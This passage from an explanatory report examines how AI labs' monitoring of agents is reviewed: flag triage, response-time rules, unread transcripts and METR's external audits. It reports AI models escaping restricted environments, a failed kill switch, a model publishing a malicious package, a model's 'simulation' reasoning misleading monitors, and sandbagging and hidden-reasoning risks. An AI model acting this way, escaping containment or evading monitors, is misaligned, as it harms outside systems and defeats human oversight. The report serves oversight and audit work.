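The second model can also make the same mistake as the first. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, and the ones that relied on a model's written reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. A triage model that read the same reasoning might discard a correct flag. People should therefore read a random sample of the flags that the triage model discards. If it discards 4,750 flags in a day and a sample of 300 contains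 no real cases, the 4,750 could still include about 47, by the rule of three.

Batch closing means making one decision for a group of similar flags. This is sensible if one broken script caused 400 of them, but a reader may open only three before closing the rest, and any real case that looks similar will be closed unread. A reviewer can find batches by looking for many flags closed in the same second with identical text. The company should report how many flags people opened individually.

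### Evidence that someone read a flag

The case system, the software that tracks flags, should automatically record when someone first opens each flag and when someone closes it, so that reviewers can't fill in the times later. A reviewer who closes a flag eight seconds after opening it can't have given it much thought, and someone who closes 600 in a single shift can't have thought much about most of them.

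The reviewer should also write down why they closed each flag, because opening a flag doesn't prove that they understood it. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives an example of an inadequate reason, in which a report dismissed an alert about unusual network traffic because the traffic served business purposes, but didn't explain how the unusual pattern fitted that business. A good reason for closing an agent flag might be "The agent deleted 40 temporary files that it had created in the same session", with a list of the files so that someone else can check it against the transcript.

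Even in a careful process, reviewers can wrongly dismiss flags. Anthropic uses automated checks to find faults in its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, and people then judge each flagged environment. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic later said that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. People who review agents' actions rather than training tasks could make the same mistake under similar pressure.

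A reviewer can estimate how often flags are wrongly closed by drawing closed flags at random and giving them to a second reader who doesn't know the first reader's decision. Suppose a company closed 150,000 flags in a month, and second readers disagree with 6 of 300. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the second readers are right, the company wrongly closed between about 1,100 and 6,500 flags that month. Some of those would be trivial, so the reviewer should also ask how serious the six were.

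The time from an action to its escalation shows whether staff had a chance to limit the harm. The reviewer should ask for the median and the slowest cases, measured from the agent's action as well as from the flag, because an average can be misleading. If 95% of flags reach the right team in 20 minutes and the other 5% take three days, the average is almost four hours, which describes neither group.

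An unannounced test flag checks the whole process. Someone with authority over the system puts a realistic prepared case in the queue, and the reviewer follows it until a person closes it or stops the agent. Some tests should arrive at night or on a Sunday. The organizer must be ready to intervene before staff shut down important work. If staff handle 20 such tests correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. More tests would narrow that range, but staff who see too many may start to assume that every serious flag is a test.

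### A designed process and one that operated

Service audits distinguish between what a company intended its staff to do, as shown in its written procedures, and what they actually did. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, for example, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period, often six to twelve months. A reviewer of agent monitoring can likewise request evidence of how the monitoring is designed and how well it has operated over time.

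| Claim | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | Written procedure and staff rota | Opening and closing times for every flag in the period |
| Severe flags reach someone at any hour | Pager settings | The time at which someone answered each page, including nights and weekends |
| Readers justify their decisions | A form with a required field for the reason | A random sample of reasons, checked against the transcripts |
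| Staff can stop an agent | A tool for stopping runs | The time of each stop command and the time at which the run ended |

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced stricter rules for responding to flags. Its report on the Hugging Face incident adds that OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

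The rules apply to training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI extended them to all use of its Astra models with tools after deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It estimates that monitoring models adds 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

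In March, OpenAI had already said that severe cases in its internal coding traffic reached human review within 30 minutes. The most important change is that staff are now expected to pause a run and no longer need proof of harm first.

How much this helps depends on what counts as a false positive. In June, on-call staff traced a network scan to an evaluation and let the run continue. The alert was correct, but the scan seemed harmless once staff had an explanation for it, as with the 49% of alerts that had a business reason in the security centre described above. If staff treat every explained alert as a false positive, they could make the same decision under the new rules. OpenAI is developing escalation triggers that include unauthorized coordination between agents, which should make such a case clearer.

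The two periods are also cumulative, so an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor first flagged its activity, or longer if nobody answers the page. OpenAI said it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically in that case.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That was well within the goal, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the flag. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also describes a failed kill switch.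 A reviewer would need to know when the responder ordered the run to stop in order to tell a slow decision from a broken control.

These times come from one incident. To judge performance against the goal, a reviewer would need the share of all alerts that met it, which The Tribune doesn't give in its account of OpenAI's October update. The update does include a simulation of the July incident, in which the upgraded system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is better evidence than OpenAI's untested August claim, but it doesn't show whether staff would stop the run. OpenAI could find out by sending on-call staff a replayed alert without telling them it was a test.

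### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Flags help only with records that a monitor has examined. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the three break-ins that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. The transcripts had existed all along, but Anthropic did not search them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Anthropic said that both it and Irregular, which built the test environments, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

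Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search. It had identified all three incidents by the next day.

The two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusion either. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned what had happened only from its July review.

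That review was also incomplete because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed some of the runs with internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, because one person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 800 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but finding all four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. The rate for unknown incidents could be even lower if Anthropic adjusted the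 search to find the known ones.

Anthropic could easily have checked its belief that the test environments had no internet access, even if that belief arguably gave it little reason to read the transcripts earlier. If a model is supposed to be offline, a reply from a public website in its transcript should trigger a flag immediately, and a simple program can do this without judging the model's intentions.

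### Privacy and employees' transcripts

An employee's conversations with an agent may contain customer data, legal advice or comments about a colleague. Employees who think their managers will read everything may move to tools that nobody monitors. Protecting user data is one reason some Anthropic employees have opted out of monitoring.

These are good reasons to limit who reads a transcript, but they apply less to evaluation and training runs, which usually contain a model working on a prepared task with no employee in the conversation. Privacy therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's evaluation transcripts went unread.

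A model can read employees' sessions first, and a person outside the employee's management can then open only the parts it flags. The system should record who opened them and when. This arrangement protects employees from casual reading and gives the reviewer evidence that someone read what was flagged.

Companies can also remove personal details first. For its work on security reports, *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* sent only anonymized data to a language-model service, under a contract that prohibited the provider from keeping, sharing or reusing it. But anonymizing a transcript can hide the harm. If an agent emails one client's file to another, a reader who sees both names blacked out won't notice the mistake. Replacing the names with "Client A" and "Client B" throughout the transcript keeps the mistake visible without identifying either client.

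An outside reviewer can do much of this checking without reading any private text. Opening times, closing times and counts are enough to calculate the share of flags that were not investigated. For second readings, the reviewer can choose flags at random and have a cleared employee from another team read them.

Some sessions may be too sensitive for anyone to read routinely. The company can still record them, keep the transcripts locked and require two people to approve access after an incident. It should include those sessions in the total when it reports what share of flagged or monitored activity its staff have reviewed.

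## What have outside reviewers been able to confirm?

Outside reviewers can count unread flags or sample sessions at random only if the company gives them access to its records. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's safety reports have relied mostly on documents and written answers. Reviewers can resolve fewer questions with these than they could with logs.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence a reviewer might obtain, from weakest to strongest.

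| Evidence | What it can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | What the company claims | Whether the claim is true |
| Internal document | Whether the public wording leaves out known gaps | Whether staff and systems do what the document describes |
| Interview | Whether one employee's experience matches the document | Anything that employee never saw or prefers not to mention |
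| Records the company selects | Whether those entries have enough detail, and how staff handled those cases | Whether the other records look the same |
| Records the reviewer selects | How often stored sessions went unscanned or flags went unread | Actions missing from the store |
| The reviewer's own test | Whether logging, permissions and alerts worked for the actions tested | Other dates, surfaces and kinds of action |
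| Record from another party | Whether the log omits or misstates actions that the other party could see | Actions that never reached the other party |

The ranking applies only to reassuring claims. A reviewer could take Anthropic's word when it admitted that its monitoring didn't cover all use of its sensitive clusters, because the company had little reason to invent that.

The order of the last two rows depends on the claim. A reviewer can test a system where no other party keeps a record, but the test covers only the actions the reviewer thought to try. A mail provider's log covers what agents actually sent, including when nobody was testing. Neither the test nor the log shows whether a monitor can recognize harmful actions.

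### What documents and answers revealed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by one of its own teams and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behavior. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions that METR's assessment depended on. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in an evaluation, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

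To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence because, if one employee in five would have known of an inconsistency and mentioned it, a single interview had only a 20% chance of revealing it. Interviewing 14 employees chosen at random would have raised the chance to about 96%.

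METR also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and Anthropic shared evidence that remains private. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of agent misbehavior, but decided against it because the collection didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's word for much of what it learned about monitoring. The review gives no figure for the share of agent activity that Anthropic recorded or monitored.

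One of METR's questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave bad intentions out of the reasoning that a monitor reads. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer without access to the records can therefore still catch an error, provided the company investigates honestly and reports what it finds.

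METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring, since a model might pursue a simple bad aim without writing about it. It recommended testing the monitors on models trained to misbehave or on incidents already identified. It also suggested that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers. Otherwise, a statement that the company found no concerning incidents may only mean that it didn't look very hard.

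By March 2026, METR had recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code "from 10% to closer to 100%" in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. For a harmful action that stands alone in its session, this could raise the chance of the monitor examining it from one in ten to near certainty. METR worked from an unredacted report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, so it relied on the company's coverage figure and did not measure coverage itself.

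The answers revealed a coverage gap in a different kind of check. Anthropic scans its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, so a clean result would not cover those environments. Anthropic had people do a basic review of the unscanned environments, which seemed no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor. A reviewer with the scan's run log could have found the gap without relying on Anthropic to disclose it.

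METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that a misaligned Claude would struggle to influence other Claude sessions unnoticed because the available channels carry plain text that models or employees monitor. METR replied that whatever triggered misbehavior in those sessions might plausibly affect the monitoring model too. If so, the monitor's failures would not be independent of the agents', and adding more scans by the same model would help less than the coverage figure suggests. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews and testing the company's review processes, including Claude Code monitoring, by attacking them.

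This review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report after reading the first. In response, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the earlier version, which covers the report as METR first received it. The later version lists the removed issues in an appendix, so readers can see which objections the revision resolved.

METR had less evidence to work from in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The public version has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use, including a section on important limitations. A reader of such a document can judge whether its argument is coherent and whether the stated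 gaps undermine it, but needs other records to check whether the monitoring covers what the document claims. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's position on the August report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

### Four companies in one assessment

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored agents. METR could run its own tests on the models, but it relied on information from the companies for most of what it learned about the monitoring.

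For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The companies supplied architectural details showing that their most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, and stated that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Using both its own results and the companies' information, METR concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work on hard tasks.

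METR produced the benchmark results itself, so readers don't have to trust the companies for them. The statements about training are weaker evidence, because Anthropic's 2025 answer to a closely related question needed correcting and because unintentional pressure could have a similar effect to deliberate training. The conclusion also applies only to hard tasks, since a model may not need written reasoning to take a harmful action that requires just one short command.

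METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behavior, although the systems varied in quality. This confirms that the monitors were running and that some of their flags were correct. The number of cases caught isn't enough to calculate a coverage rate without the number missed, and the executive summary doesn't state what share of activity the monitors examined.

Outside staff embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 also found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*.

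### Why companies restrict access

Besides private data, logs can contain details of how a company trains its models. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about leaks of its model architecture, since evaluators may also work for other companies.

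Every reviewer who takes copies of a company's logs also gives attackers another place to steal them from. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR has largely accepted the redactions that Anthropic made for these reasons. The 2025 redactions covered subjects such as how Anthropic filters training data, and METR judged them reasonable. METR thought all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were defensible, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

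These concerns justify letting the company control what information a reviewer takes away, but they don't require the company to choose which records the reviewer reads. A reviewer can pick session numbers at random, read those sessions on the company's computers and take away only counts. If a session contains privileged legal advice, the company can withhold it and say so, and the reviewer can report how many of the selected sessions were withheld.

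Independent selection matters because a company can miss relevant records without meaning to mislead anyone. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the July attack left out most of the relevant activity, and Anthropic's search for unauthorized access missed a whole set of runs. METR's involvement revealed both gaps, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the missed runs.

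### Who approves what the public reads

The terms of METR's reviews have varied widely, as the table shows.

| Review | What a company could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Publication review under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Redactions and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
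| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Release of its own non-public information, but not approval of the public report | METR left out some supporting details |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on the misalignment section, October 2026 | Redactions and a veto over publication | No redactions; minor changes that left the conclusions alone |

An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR says its conclusions didn't change during publication review, and the published disagreements support that, but readers can't see what a reviewer decided not to raise.

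The Frontier Risk Report removed the veto but let any company leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, the public wouldn't know. The report could then make the industry's monitoring look better than it was, even if every sentence about the remaining four companies was accurate.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. A commenter on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR answers that this was a pilot, that it had more access and editorial independence than in earlier work,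 and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. The companies took part voluntarily, so stricter terms might have produced no report at all.

Even a reviewer with deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The review covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it is useful here mainly for these terms. In METR's accompanying report on the same question, some of the findings that most informed its conclusions were redacted, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive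 self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) Readers then have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't examine. That is still better than trusting the company alone, especially if the reviewer says that key evidence is missing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and the first team has begun work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing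 the redacted material, according to Clubic.

Whether the team can inspect logs depends on what "comparable" means. An in-house team that assesses risk from internal agents would normally need the agents' transcripts, so METR's staff can probably read at least some of them. The wording doesn't guarantee that they can search every log, choose their own samples or obtain the model servers' request records. Clubic lists customer data, model architecture and privileged exchanges with lawyers among the exclusions. The team may therefore be able to check monitoring inside Anthropic but not the logs of agents that customers run.

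Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says it is in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Clubic describes a three-tier system for these partners, so their access may differ from METR's.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves, so for now each company can define the term for itself.

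Who should pay outside reviewers is also unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Losing one client may not threaten a company as large as Accenture, but the team that holds the contract may still want to keep it. METR avoids this conflict by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, companies do give METR model access and free usage, and it needs their permission to enter.

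Some security professionals doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that anything it didn't get to would go unreviewed. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

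His objection is stronger for finding unknown surfaces, which takes time and familiarity with the company, than for estimating a rate. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many sessions the team reads, not how many the company runs. At ten minutes each, reading 300 random sessions takes 50 hours, or a little over a day for each of the six team members. If they find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of bad sessions. A limit of 0.1% would take 500 hours, or about two weeks for the whole team. Long agent runs would take more time to read, and a separate estimate for each surface would multiply the work.

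The team could do this only if it could draw the sample itself. When METR publishes its first assessment from inside Anthropic, readers should check which logs METR's staff could search, who chose the sessions they read, and how many of their requests Anthropic refused.
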